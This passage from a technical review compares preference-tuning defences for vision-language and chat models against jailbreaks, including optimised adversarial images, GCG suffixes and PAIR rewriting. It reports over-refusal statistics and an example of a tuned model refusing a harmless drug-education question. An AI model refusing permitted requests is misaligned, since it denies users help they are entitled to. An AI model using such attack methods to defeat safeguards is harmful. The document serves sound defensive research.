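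Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute, gave more uneven results. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. After DPO with LoRA on 30,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, with or without the agreeable opening. But its ASR was still 9.8% on MM-SafetyBench and 14.0% on HarmEval, which testing on AdvBench alone would have missed. On the generated pictures, its ASR was 7.74%, exactly the same as before tuning.

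### Models that already refuse

LLaVA-1.5 complied with nearly every AdvBench request before tuning, so it had much room to improve. Zhang and colleagues also used DPO on two VLMs that already refused most plain AdvBench requests. The average ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell from 16.2% to 1.0% for InternLM-XComposer and from 14.3% to 1.6% for QwenVL-Chat. On AdvBench with the agreeable opening, it fell from 97.9% to 0.4% for InternLM-XComposer and from 72.7% to 4.6% for QwenVL-Chat. DPO thus reduces attack success on more than one VLM, at least when the attacks are simple.

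The gains can be much smaller in text models. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied plain DPO to three chat models, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. They tested the models on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and against two jailbreak methods. GCG used suffixes optimised on other models, and PAIR used an attacker model to rewrite a request for up to 20 rounds. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after DPO.

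| Text model | StrongReject | Transferred GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 19.5 → 16.0 | 2.6 → 6.5 | 42 → 24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.9 → 29.7 | 23.0 → 34.8 | 68 → 28 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.5 → 21.2 | 24.7 → 9.5 | 56 → 44 |

DPO reduced harmful answers to plain requests on all three models, but GCG suffixes worked more often afterwards on two of them. The jailbreak samples were small (50 requests for PAIR). Zhao and colleagues were also promoting a modified version of DPO, so they had no reason to look for the best settings for standard DPO. Still, the results are far from the near-zero rates on SPA-VL.

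### Separate preferences for helpfulness and safety

Ji and colleagues used separate preferences for helpfulness and safety in Safe RLHF-V, whereas SPA-VL used a single judgment. They built a new dataset for it, BeaverTails-V, partly because they thought the images in existing datasets mattered too little.

To check this, they sent each dataset's harmful requests to two VLMs with and without the pictures. For Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the picture raised the ASR from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two increases were similar, at about 19 and 22 percentage points. The criticism of SPA-VL therefore holds for Qwen2-VL-7B but not for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

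To build BeaverTails-V, Ji and colleagues searched the web for pictures in 20 categories of harm and filtered them by hand. A VLM wrote eight prompts for each picture, and several other VLMs answered them. For each of the 32,000 prompts, the researchers paired a randomly chosen answer with the one least similar to it in meaning. They also graded the harm in unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe.

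They then trained two scoring models. The reward model $R(x,y)$ learns from the helpfulness preferences in the same way as in ordinary RLHF. The cost model $C(x,y)$ learns which answer is more harmful, but it also has to learn where harm begins. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_s))\big] - k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(z_h\,C(x,y_h)) + \log\sigma(z_s\,C(x,y_s))\big]$$

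Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_s$ is the safer one. Each answer's label $z$ is $+1$ if it is harmful and $-1$ if it is safe, and $k$ sets the weight of the second part. The first part only ranks the two answers. The second pushes the cost above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones, which matters when both answers are harmful or both are safe.

The VLM's training goal is then to be as helpful as possible without crossing that line:

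$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0$$

As written, the limit applies to every answer. To make the problem solvable, Ji and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the cost:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the model's expected reward and cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of harm. After each round of training, the price changes according to how the cost compares with a limit $b$:

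$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big[\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\theta) - b)\big]$$

With a limit of 0 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, an expected cost of 2 would raise $\lambda$ by 0.2, and an expected cost of −1 would lower it by 0.1. The projection keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a ceiling $\nu_{\max}$, which Ji and colleagues added because the model could collapse without it. In their training run, $\lambda$ quickly rose to the ceiling, stayed there while the model became safer, and eventually fell back to zero.

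Adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ during training made the method much easier to use. When $\lambda$ was fixed in advance on Qwen2-VL-7B, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adjustable multiplier, the tuned model beat the base model about 70% of the time on both safety and helpfulness, whatever the starting value.

The limit can still allow harmful answers, because the penalty acts on the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one clearly harmful answer with a cost of 5 would satisfy a limit of zero. The cost model also makes mistakes. When trained on 30,000 pairs, it gave 89.7% of answers the correct sign.

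### What the separate preferences achieved

Ji and colleagues report win rates instead of ASR. GPT-4o compared each tuned model's answers with those of its base model, and 50% means no change. They tuned LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, all with about 7 billion parameters, and used five sets of test questions. Safe RLHF-V beat the base model on both safety and helpfulness in every case. Averaged over the five sets, the win rates were:

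| Base model | Safety win rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7 | 72.9 |

The paper's headline figures are gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These are close to how far LLaVA-1.6's average win rates exceed 50% in relative terms, and they don't measure a drop in attack success. A win rate doesn't show how often the model still gives harmful answers, because the less harmful of two answers can still be harmful. Qwen2-VL, the newest of the three models, dates from 2024, so the effect on current VLMs could be quite different.

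Training LLaVA-1.5 with PPO on only the safety preferences gave it a safety win rate of 95.7% on the BeaverTails-V test questions, compared with 57.9% for Safe RLHF-V. Safe RLHF-V's constrained training improves helpfulness and safety together, but a developer who cares only about attack success would do better with the simpler method.

The paper's 40.9% average safety improvement comes from Beaver-Guard-V, a separate model that checks requests and answers, not from tuning the VLM. If an answer looks harmful, Beaver-Guard-V has the VLM try again, up to five times. Such a filter can help any VLM without changing its weights, but it can also block harmless content. The version with graded harm levels wrongly flagged 20% of safe cases, and the version with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels wrongly flagged 47%.

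### Tuning for helpfulness or against hallucination

Ji and colleagues used one dataset for several kinds of tuning, so their results show how much the choice of label matters. The table gives safety win rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on four of the test sets, including VLSBench, another safety benchmark. RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF are the two older methods aimed at reducing hallucination.

| Tuning | BeaverTails-V | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | VLSBench |
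|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety preferences | 79.3 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| DPO, helpfulness preferences | 23.5 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 44.1 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 57.9 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 61.1 |
| RLHF-V | 56.2 | 68.7 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 43.5 | 51.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 |

DPO with safety labels made the model much safer on BeaverTails-V, while DPO with helpfulness labels on data from the same source made it much less safe. On the other three sets, tuning for helpfulness left safety about the same or slightly worse.

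Tuning against hallucination had no consistent effect. RLHF-V made LLaVA-1.5 safer on two of these sets and less safe on the other two. On Qwen2-VL, its safety win rate was below 50% on all five sets (32.2% to 49.1%). This is not surprising, since learning not to invent objects in a picture does not train a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore cannot count on "trustworthiness" tuning to make a VLM harder to jailbreak. The evidence comes from a single paper and a single judge, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

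Safety tuning may also make hallucination worse. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on POPE, which measures how well a model can tell whether particular objects are in a picture. The score fell from 85.9 to 78.6 after DPO on 30,000 pairs and to 82.8 after PPO. They say tuning did not significantly reduce the model's general ability. That is fair for most of their eight tests, but POPE showed the largest drop, and it was worst in the DPO model with the best safety results.

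### Refusing harmless requests

One of the published examples suggests that the same DPO model had become too cautious. When asked which illegal drugs are most likely to cause lasting physical and psychological damage, the original LLaVA named three and described their risks, but the tuned model refused to give any information about illegal substances or their consequences. Zhang and colleagues present the refusal as a reduction in harm, but a drug education leaflet would answer the same question.

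A single example cannot show how often this happens. Better evidence comes from text models. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, took eight base models from different families, gave them SFT on general instructions, and then tuned them with DPO on safety preferences. They measured over-refusal with XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless requests that contain alarming words. They also tested identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that keeps the gap between the two answers from growing without limit, and their own method, Suan, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Averaging their results over the eight models gives these percentages:

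| Training | HarmBench ASR | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 25.3 | 31.7 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

DPO cut the attack success rate by almost nine tenths, but it also made the models refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests on XSTest and a third on OR-Bench. All eight models refused harmless requests, with rates on OR-Bench ranging from 11.1% for Gemma-2 to 45.4% for Mistral. The DPO version of Mistral, for example, refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching.

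Suan's results suggest that a developer can avoid much of this over-refusal by accepting a somewhat higher ASR. But Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings partly by its scores on XSTest, one of the tests in the table, and ran the other methods with their defaults. DPO might also refuse less if it were carefully tuned. Because the SFT stage contained no safety training, we don't know whether SFT on refusals would have caused the same problem.

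A VLM could over-refuse more or less than these text models. About half of the SPA-VL training questions were harmless, which should help train the model to answer such questions. But a VLM can also mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one because of the image.

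## What changes when attacks are put into the preference training?

Ordinary preference tuning trains a model on harmful requests, but not on pictures that an attacker has optimised to get past its refusals. After Weng and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 with plain DPO, it complied with under 1% of well-known text jailbreaks drawn as pictures, but with 33% of 200 harmful requests when they used its weights to optimise a separate picture for each. Their remedy, adversary-aware DPO, attacks the model during training and puts the attacked pictures into the preference data. This lowered compliance with the optimised attacks from 33% to 0.5%.

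### Training against the worst picture

The method builds on adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. In symbols, the developer tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss for the desired answer $y$, $\delta$ is a change to the picture in $x$, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows. The attacker looks for the change that increases the loss most (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the changed picture (the outer minimum). In practice, training alternates between using PGD to attack the current model and updating the weights on the attacked picture. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, so a model that learns to resist strong attacks this way may not resist the strongest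 ones.

Each harmful training example has a picture, a request, a refusal $y_w$ and a harmful answer $y_l$. The attack looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta)$$

The attack only approximates the inner maximum of the formula above, because it ignores the refusal, which the training loss also depends on. A picture that made the harmful answer slightly less likely but the refusal much less likely could produce a higher loss than the picture the attack finds.

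### The robust reference model and the attacked-image loss

DPO measures all changes against a reference model, normally a copy that has never been trained on an attack. Weng and colleagues first train a more robust reference by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x+\delta^*) - a \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely when the picture is attacked. The second term uses an ordinary question $x_u$ with a good answer $y_u$ to keep the model useful, and $a$ sets the weight of this term. This stage is really SFT on attacked pictures, because the harmful answer guides the attack but does not appear in the loss.

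The second stage is DPO with attacked pictures. If $x'$ is the input with the attacked picture, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the scaled margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of the refusal divided by the probability of the harmful answer, for the model in training on the attacked picture. The second is the same ratio for the reference model on the clean picture. The margin is positive only if the first ratio is larger than the second.

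Suppose the model starts out identical to its reference, and an attack lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 3 and raises that of the harmful answer by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (-3 - 5) = -0.8$, the preference probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Plain DPO would start from a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Training therefore has to cancel the whole effect of the attack to reach the margin where plain DPO starts.

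The derivation of DPO still holds with this mix of attacked and clean pictures, because both answers in a pair share the same two pictures and so the factor $Z$ cancels. The implied objective is to earn a high reward on the attacked picture while staying close to the reference model's answers on the clean one.

The training set had only 200 harmful pairs and 500 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data. In the main experiments, the preferred answer to every harmful request was the same one-sentence refusal.

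### Results on LLaVA

Weng and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately and together. The table gives the ASR in per cent. The first two columns show white-box attacks on 200 text requests from HarmBench. One uses the universal-image method of Qi and colleagues, and the other optimises a separate image for each request. The last three columns show the fixed attacks from MultiTrust.

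| Model and training | Universal image | One image per request | Drawn text jailbreaks | FigStep and MM-SafetyBench | Typed text jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untuned | 64.5 | 84.0 | 22.2 | 55.1 | 42.0 |
| SFT | 19.0 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 27.1 |
| Plain DPO | 12.0 | 33.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Robust reference only | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Attacked-image loss only | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
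| Full method | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, untuned | 33.5 | 48.5 | 8.5 | 58.3 | 56.2 |
| SFT | 6.5 | 22.5 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 34.2 |
| Plain DPO | 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 27.1 |
| Robust reference only | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Attacked-image loss only | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 21.3 |
| Full method | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

The SFT results show most clearly why testing only with known attacks is not enough. On LLaVA-1.5, SFT almost eliminated drawn text jailbreaks, but an attacker with access to the weights still succeeded on three in four requests. The universal image succeeded much less often against the same model (19%), probably because a single image has to work for every request.

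On LLaVA-1.5, successful attacks fell from 66 with plain DPO to 1 with the full method, a drop far too large to be chance. Many of the smaller differences could be chance. The full method and the robust reference alone differ by one request under the one-image attack, and by five under the universal image, where the full method did worse. For LLaVA-1.6, the published paper gives the full method's one-image ASR as 0.0% in one table and 0.5% in another, which is also a difference of one request. The success rates also can't show whether the attacks were strong enough to properly test the tuned models.

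### Which part does the work?

On LLaVA-1.5, the robust reference alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. On LLaVA-1.6, it made no detectable difference to the one-image attack (17 successes, compared with 14 for plain DPO). But it cut the success rate of typed jailbreaks from 27.1% to 2.4%. The attacked-image loss reduced that rate much less on both models.

Weng and colleagues' explanation is that the attacked-image loss uses attacks that change only the picture, so it may not generalise to harmful text. But in this version of the method, the attacks used to train the reference also change only the picture. The reference stage may simply make the model more inclined to refuse, since it directly trains one fixed refusal. This fits the usefulness scores, which fell more in both versions with a robust reference than in the version without one.

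The table doesn't include the robust reference model before any DPO, which is the most important missing comparison for judging whether preference tuning itself provides the protection. If that model already resists the one-image attack, most of the protection comes from SFT on attacked images, and the preferences add little.

Weng and colleagues also used different training settings for the two methods on LLaVA-1.5, with $\beta$ at 0.1 for plain DPO and 0.01 for the full method. Reaching a preference probability of 0.99 takes a scaled margin of about 4.6, which is a log-probability gap of 46 for plain DPO and 460 for the full method. The full method's loss therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart long after plain DPO's has levelled off. For Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, both methods used the same $\beta$, so this difference doesn't affect comparisons on those models.

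The published paper adds a baseline that trains on attacked pictures without a reference model. Its loss is $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x') - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')$. After this training, LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 17.5% under the one-image attack and 28.4% on typed jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues say that the second term dominates and pushes the model to give every output a low probability. However, only the first term has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing the loss by making the harmful answer $y_l$ less likely, whatever happens to the refusal $y_w$. DPO's logistic function flattens out, which removes most of that incentive. The baseline was trained for only two passes through the data, so the missing reference model may not be the only reason it did worse.

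*Eyes Closed, Safety On*, which needs no training, worked surprisingly well against optimised images. It converts suspicious images into text before the model answers, which should discard much of the noise the attacker added. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's one-image ASR to 25.0%, compared with 33.0% for plain DPO, and barely affected usefulness. It did little against typed jailbreaks, which still succeeded 37.3% of the time.

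### Newer models

The published study also covers three VLMs with different designs, though all are from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent with one optimised image per request. The last column gives results for training in which the preferred answers explain the safety problem instead of just refusing.

| Model | Untuned | Plain DPO | Full method | Full method, explained refusals |
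|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.0 | 33.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.5 | 33.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

The full method helped on every model, but InternVL2 still complied with 18 of the 200 requests. On the two Qwen models, plain DPO had already removed most of the risk measured with this attack. The method looks best on LLaVA-1.5, because that model started out weakest and still had much room to improve after plain DPO.

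Training on attacked images also helps when IPO replaces DPO. Qwen2.5-VL's ASR under the one-image attack was 9.5% with IPO alone, and fell to 0.5% when Weng and colleagues added attacked images to the IPO training.

They also compared their models with commercial systems on the fixed MultiTrust attacks. The attacks' average success rates were between 0.07% and 2.9% against the four tuned models, compared with 4.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8.7% against GPT-4o and 49.4% against Gemini 2 Pro. These results do not show that a 7-billion-parameter research model is safer in general use. The attacks were public, some resembled the research models' training pictures, and newer systems have since replaced all three commercial ones.

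### The cost in usefulness

LLaVABench has 60 open questions about pictures, and GPT-4 grades each response against a model answer. The full method reduced LLaVA-1.5's score from 59.5 to 48.2 and LLaVA-1.6's from 66.8 to 50.9. Weng and colleagues call this a "slight trade-off", but the models lost 19% and 24% of their scores. A user would probably notice. Scores for all five models show how much of the loss each kind of training causes:

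| Model | Untuned | Plain DPO | Full method | Full method, explained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.5 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 57.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.8 | 59.1 | 50.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.0 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1 | 96.5 | 87.0 | 93.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 73.3 | 73.9 | 63.2 | 72.2 |

Plain DPO causes almost half of the loss on the two LLaVA models. It causes almost none on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2, where nearly all of the loss comes from the full method. With only 60 questions, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence of a real change.

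The damage also depends on the kind of question. On MMStar, a multiple-choice test, the full method changed the LLaVA scores by only one point, raising LLaVA-1.5's and lowering LLaVA-1.6's. An overcautious model does worse on open questions, where it can decline or say very little, than on multiple-choice ones.

The first version of the paper attributed the loss to adversarial training. The published version attributes it to the use of a bare refusal as the preferred answer to every harmful request. To test this, it replaces those refusals with answers written by GPT-4o that explain why a request is unsafe. The change recovered between 66% and 89% of the loss on LLaVABench and raised the one-image ASR by at most 1.5 percentage points. Most of the loss therefore came from the wording of the preferred answer rather than from the attacks.

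Explained refusals might also help plain DPO, but Weng and colleagues did not test that combination. They also note that the approach relies on a stronger model to write the explanations.

Their choice of the weight $a$ on ordinary questions is hard to defend. They plotted the ASR and the false harm rate on MM-Vet against $a$ and chose the value where the two curves cross. But the curves have separate vertical axes with different scales, so stretching either axis would move the crossing point. A developer could instead set a limit on the false harm rate and choose the value of $a$ that gives the lowest ASR within that limit.

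Attacking the model during training makes each iteration slower. On LLaVA-1.5, an iteration took 227 seconds, compared with 45 for plain DPO and 28 for SFT. On Qwen2-VL, it took 396 seconds, compared with 84 and 31. A faster attack might be enough. Weng and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step instead of PGD's many small ones, using only the attacked-image loss. The one-image ASR was lower than with PGD on LLaVA-1.5 (4.0% compared with 8.5%), slightly higher on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, and clearly higher on InternVL2 (26.0% compared with 19.0%).

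### How close is the training to the test?

The training and test requests both come from HarmBench. In addition to the 80 multimodal pairs, Weng and colleagues built 120 training pairs from text prompts that HarmBench provides for adversarial training. Direct copies between the training and test sets are unlikely if HarmBench kept these prompts separate from its standard requests, but Weng and colleagues don't report checking for repeated or reworded requests.

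The training and test attacks are also similar. Forty of the training requests came with a blank picture altered by PGD. The one-image test, MMPGDBlank, also uses PGD and, judging by its name, starts from a blank picture. Another 80 training pairs contain drawn words or generated scenes, as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench do. The low success rates are therefore good evidence of resistance to attacks that resemble the training, but weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones.

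The universal-image test is a little more independent of the training, which optimised a separate change for each example. On this test, LLaVA-1.5 trained with the full method had an ASR of 5.0%, its highest in any column.

### Attacking the model's internal activations

A change to the pixels cannot represent a change to the wording of a request. Weng and colleagues hoped to cover both with a variant that attacks the vectors inside the language model, where image and text have already been combined. They split the model into a part $h$ that computes these internal vectors and a part $g$ that turns them into an answer, and looked for

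$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \log g(y_l \mid h(x) + \delta)$$

They applied these changes at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 and kept the rest of the method the same. Optimising words directly would have been much slower.

The full internal version resisted these attacks less well than the version that attacks pixels. On LLaVA-1.5, its ASR was 2.0% under the one-image attack and 2.2% on typed jailbreaks, compared with 0.5% and 0.2% for the pixel version. On LLaVA-1.6, its ASR was 10.5% and 24.9%, compared with at most 0.5% and 8.4%. The gap on typed jailbreaks matters more, because the internal version should have handled those attacks better. On LLaVA-1.6, it was also no better than plain DPO against optimised pictures.

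The internal version did preserve usefulness on LLaVA-1.6. It scored 42.6 on MM-Vet, another test with open questions, compared with 43.1 for the untuned model and 37.6 for the pixel version. Some of the pixel version's resistance may therefore come from general caution that the internal version lacks.

The first version of the paper suggests that the results are weak because the model overfits to particular patterns in its internal vectors, while the second suggests that internal changes are too abstract to resemble real attacks and harder to optimise well. The experiments do not test either explanation. An unrestricted internal change might also create vectors that no picture or text could produce, so the model would be training against impossible attacks.

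### What the internal representations look like

Weng and colleagues also examined how attacks and training affect LLaVA-1.5's last hidden state, the vector used to predict the next word. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the hidden states for four groups of requests: clearly harmful, clearly harmless, HarmBench requests, and the same HarmBench requests under attack.

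In the untuned model, the HarmBench requests lay near the harmful group, and both white-box attacks moved them towards the harmless group. After training with either component or the full method, the attacked requests stayed much closer to the harmful group. SFT did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that the trained models recognise harmful requests better even under attack.

The plots are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it. Vectors that lead to refusal may differ from those that lead to compliance, regardless of what the model has recognised. The plots could therefore reflect the change in behaviour without explaining it. A stronger test would move an attacked request's vector back towards the harmful group and check whether the model then refuses.

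The figure also has no panel for plain DPO, so it cannot show whether the effect came from the attacked pictures or would have appeared with preference tuning alone. The plot shows only a few directions, so distances measured in the full space would be more convincing than how the clusters look.

### AdPO: training the encoder to ignore noise

AdPO, despite its similar name, deals with noise that makes a model misread a picture, not with refusals. Liu and colleagues form each preference pair from the model's descriptions of a clean picture and an attacked copy, and they train only the image encoder.

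Here $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the attacked one, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the model's descriptions of them. If $\Delta(y, x)$ is how far the log-probability of answer $y$ to input $x$ has moved from its value under the reference model, the preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w, x) - \Delta(y_l, x')]\big)$$

Nobody has to label the pictures, because the model generates both answers. The loss has the same form as DPO's, but each answer now has its own input, so the terms $\beta \log Z(x)$ and $\beta \log Z(x')$ no longer cancel. The loss leaves them out anyway, so the method has to be justified by how well it works rather than by DPO's derivation.

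The loss also doesn't require the model to give the correct description of an attacked picture. The model could lower the loss by making the wrong description unlikely and replacing it with another wrong one. A second term, with weight $\lambda$, therefore trains the model on the correct description. In the first version of the paper, this term was ordinary SFT on $y_w$ given $x'$. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model already gives it, so a token at 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one at 0.01. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the model in effect learns to raise the token's probability instead of its logarithm. This concentrates training on tokens that the model already rates as likely, which Liu and colleagues expect to reduce overfitting.

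The first version is inconsistent about $\lambda$. According to its description of the method, a higher value improves performance on attacked pictures and a lower one helps on clean pictures, but its discussion of the experiments has this the other way round. With the revised loss in the ICLR version, raising $\lambda$ made the model considerably more robust and hardly changed its performance on clean pictures, with the best results near $\lambda = 1$. This is expected, because $\lambda$ controls how much the training emphasises attacked pictures.

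To save computation, Liu and colleagues trained the encoder inside a small VLM with a 450-million-parameter language model. They then put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing the rest of that model.

### How well does the robust encoder see?

In the main test, LLaVA captions 500 pictures from COCO, a standard image collection. The captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely their wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. The table compares AdPO with other defences that retrain the encoder. TeCoA and TGA-ZSR use category labels to keep pictures matched with the right text, and FARE pulls the features of an attacked picture back towards those of the clean one. AdvSimplex is a newer defence from 2025.

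| Encoder | Budget in training | Clean | Attack at ε = 2/255 | Attack at ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| TGA-ZSR | 4/255 | 100.2 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| AdPO, first version | 4/255 | 109.2 | 65.3 | 47.8 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| AdvSimplex | 2/255 | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 |
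| AdPO, first version | 2/255 | 114.3 | 62.7 | 40.7 |
| AdPO, ICLR version | 2/255 | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 |

With the original encoder, captions of attacked pictures were almost worthless, scoring 3.1 at the larger attack budget. AdPO's first version raised that score to 47.8 but lowered the score on clean pictures by about 5%. The ICLR version trained on weaker attacks, reached nearly the same robustness (47.6), and lost almost nothing on clean pictures. Its score under attack is well under half of the clean score, so a barely visible attack still does serious damage.

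AdPO's lead over other defences was less consistent when the model had to answer questions. On TextVQA, which asks about words in pictures, AdPO's first version, when trained at 4/255, scored 10.1 at the larger attack budget, while FARE scored 10.9. In the ICLR version, AdPO scored 17.6 and the best other defence scored 10.0, though all of them had been trained at the smaller budget. The revised second term is the most likely reason for the improvement.

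The trained encoder also worked in OpenFlamingo-9B, a VLM with a different design and language model. Using an encoder trained at 2/255 raised the captioning score at the larger attack budget from 1.1 to 29.4, while the clean score went from 79.7 to 79.6. A developer can therefore train such an encoder with little compute and reuse it in other VLMs, as long as they were built on the same original encoder.

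Liu and colleagues also tested targeted attacks on LLaVA. They used five target sentences, including false news and bad medical advice, with 20 pictures for each and 10,000 optimisation steps. The attack worked on all 100 pictures with the original encoder and on none with AdPO.

This is a large improvement over no defence, but it is weak evidence that AdPO is better than its rivals, which allowed between 3 and 6 successful attacks. The paper gives TeCoA's average as 4%, although its five rows add up to 6 out of 100. In the paper's first version, all the rival encoders trained at 4/255 also scored 0%. With only 100 attempts, AdPO's true attack success rate could be about 3%.

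Changing the preference loss made little difference, though SimPO did slightly worse than the other losses. In the first version's tests on VQAv2, a general question-answering set, three DPO variants scored between 32.0 and 32.6 on attacked pictures, while SimPO scored 30.7. Liu and colleagues suggest this could be because SimPO has no reference model. That would agree with the weak results of the reference-free baseline for adversary-aware DPO, but a gap of under two points is little evidence.

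None of these scores measures refusals. AdPO and safety tuning change different parts of a VLM, so a developer could try using both.

### Steering the model with preferences

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights. *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines it with preference training in a method called SPO-VLM. Unlike the methods above, SPO-VLM does not optimise attacks during training, but it offers a way to get the same protection with less computation.

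In the first stage, they run the model on two sets of examples, one with the wanted behaviour and one with the unwanted, and record the activations at one layer. Subtracting the averages gives a direction that separates the two:

$$v_j = \text{mean activation}_{\text{wanted}} - \text{mean activation}_{\text{unwanted}}$$

They compute such a vector for each of three text datasets and add the three vectors together with fixed weights. Adding the combined vector to the model's activations pushes its answers towards the desired behaviour.

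The second stage improves the vector with a modified PPO. Each training example has a preferred and a rejected answer, and the update depends on how much more the vector raises the probability of the preferred one. It also depends on a reward for low toxicity and consistency with the picture. As printed, the picture part of the reward has the wrong sign, since it falls as the image and its caption become more similar. This may be a misprint, but anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code.

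The table compares the original models with SPO-VLM and with ASTRA, an earlier steering defence. The first two result columns give the ASR in per cent. MM-Vet and MME measure visual understanding.

| Model | Defence | AdvBench | Anthropic's harmful prompts | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None | 19.2 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 1,742 |
| | ASTRA | 5.9 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 1,086 |
| | SPO-VLM | 4.8 | 3.2 | 31.1 | 1,370 |
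| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 75.0 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 1,630 |
| | ASTRA | 7.7 | 5.2 | 48.7 | 685 |
| | SPO-VLM | 6.4 | 4.5 | 49.8 | 1,753 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 36.8 | 74.0 | 28.6 | 1,560 |
| | ASTRA | 5.8 | 24.1 | 14.9 | 1,320 |
| | SPO-VLM | 4.4 | 12.2 | 20.2 | 1,489 |

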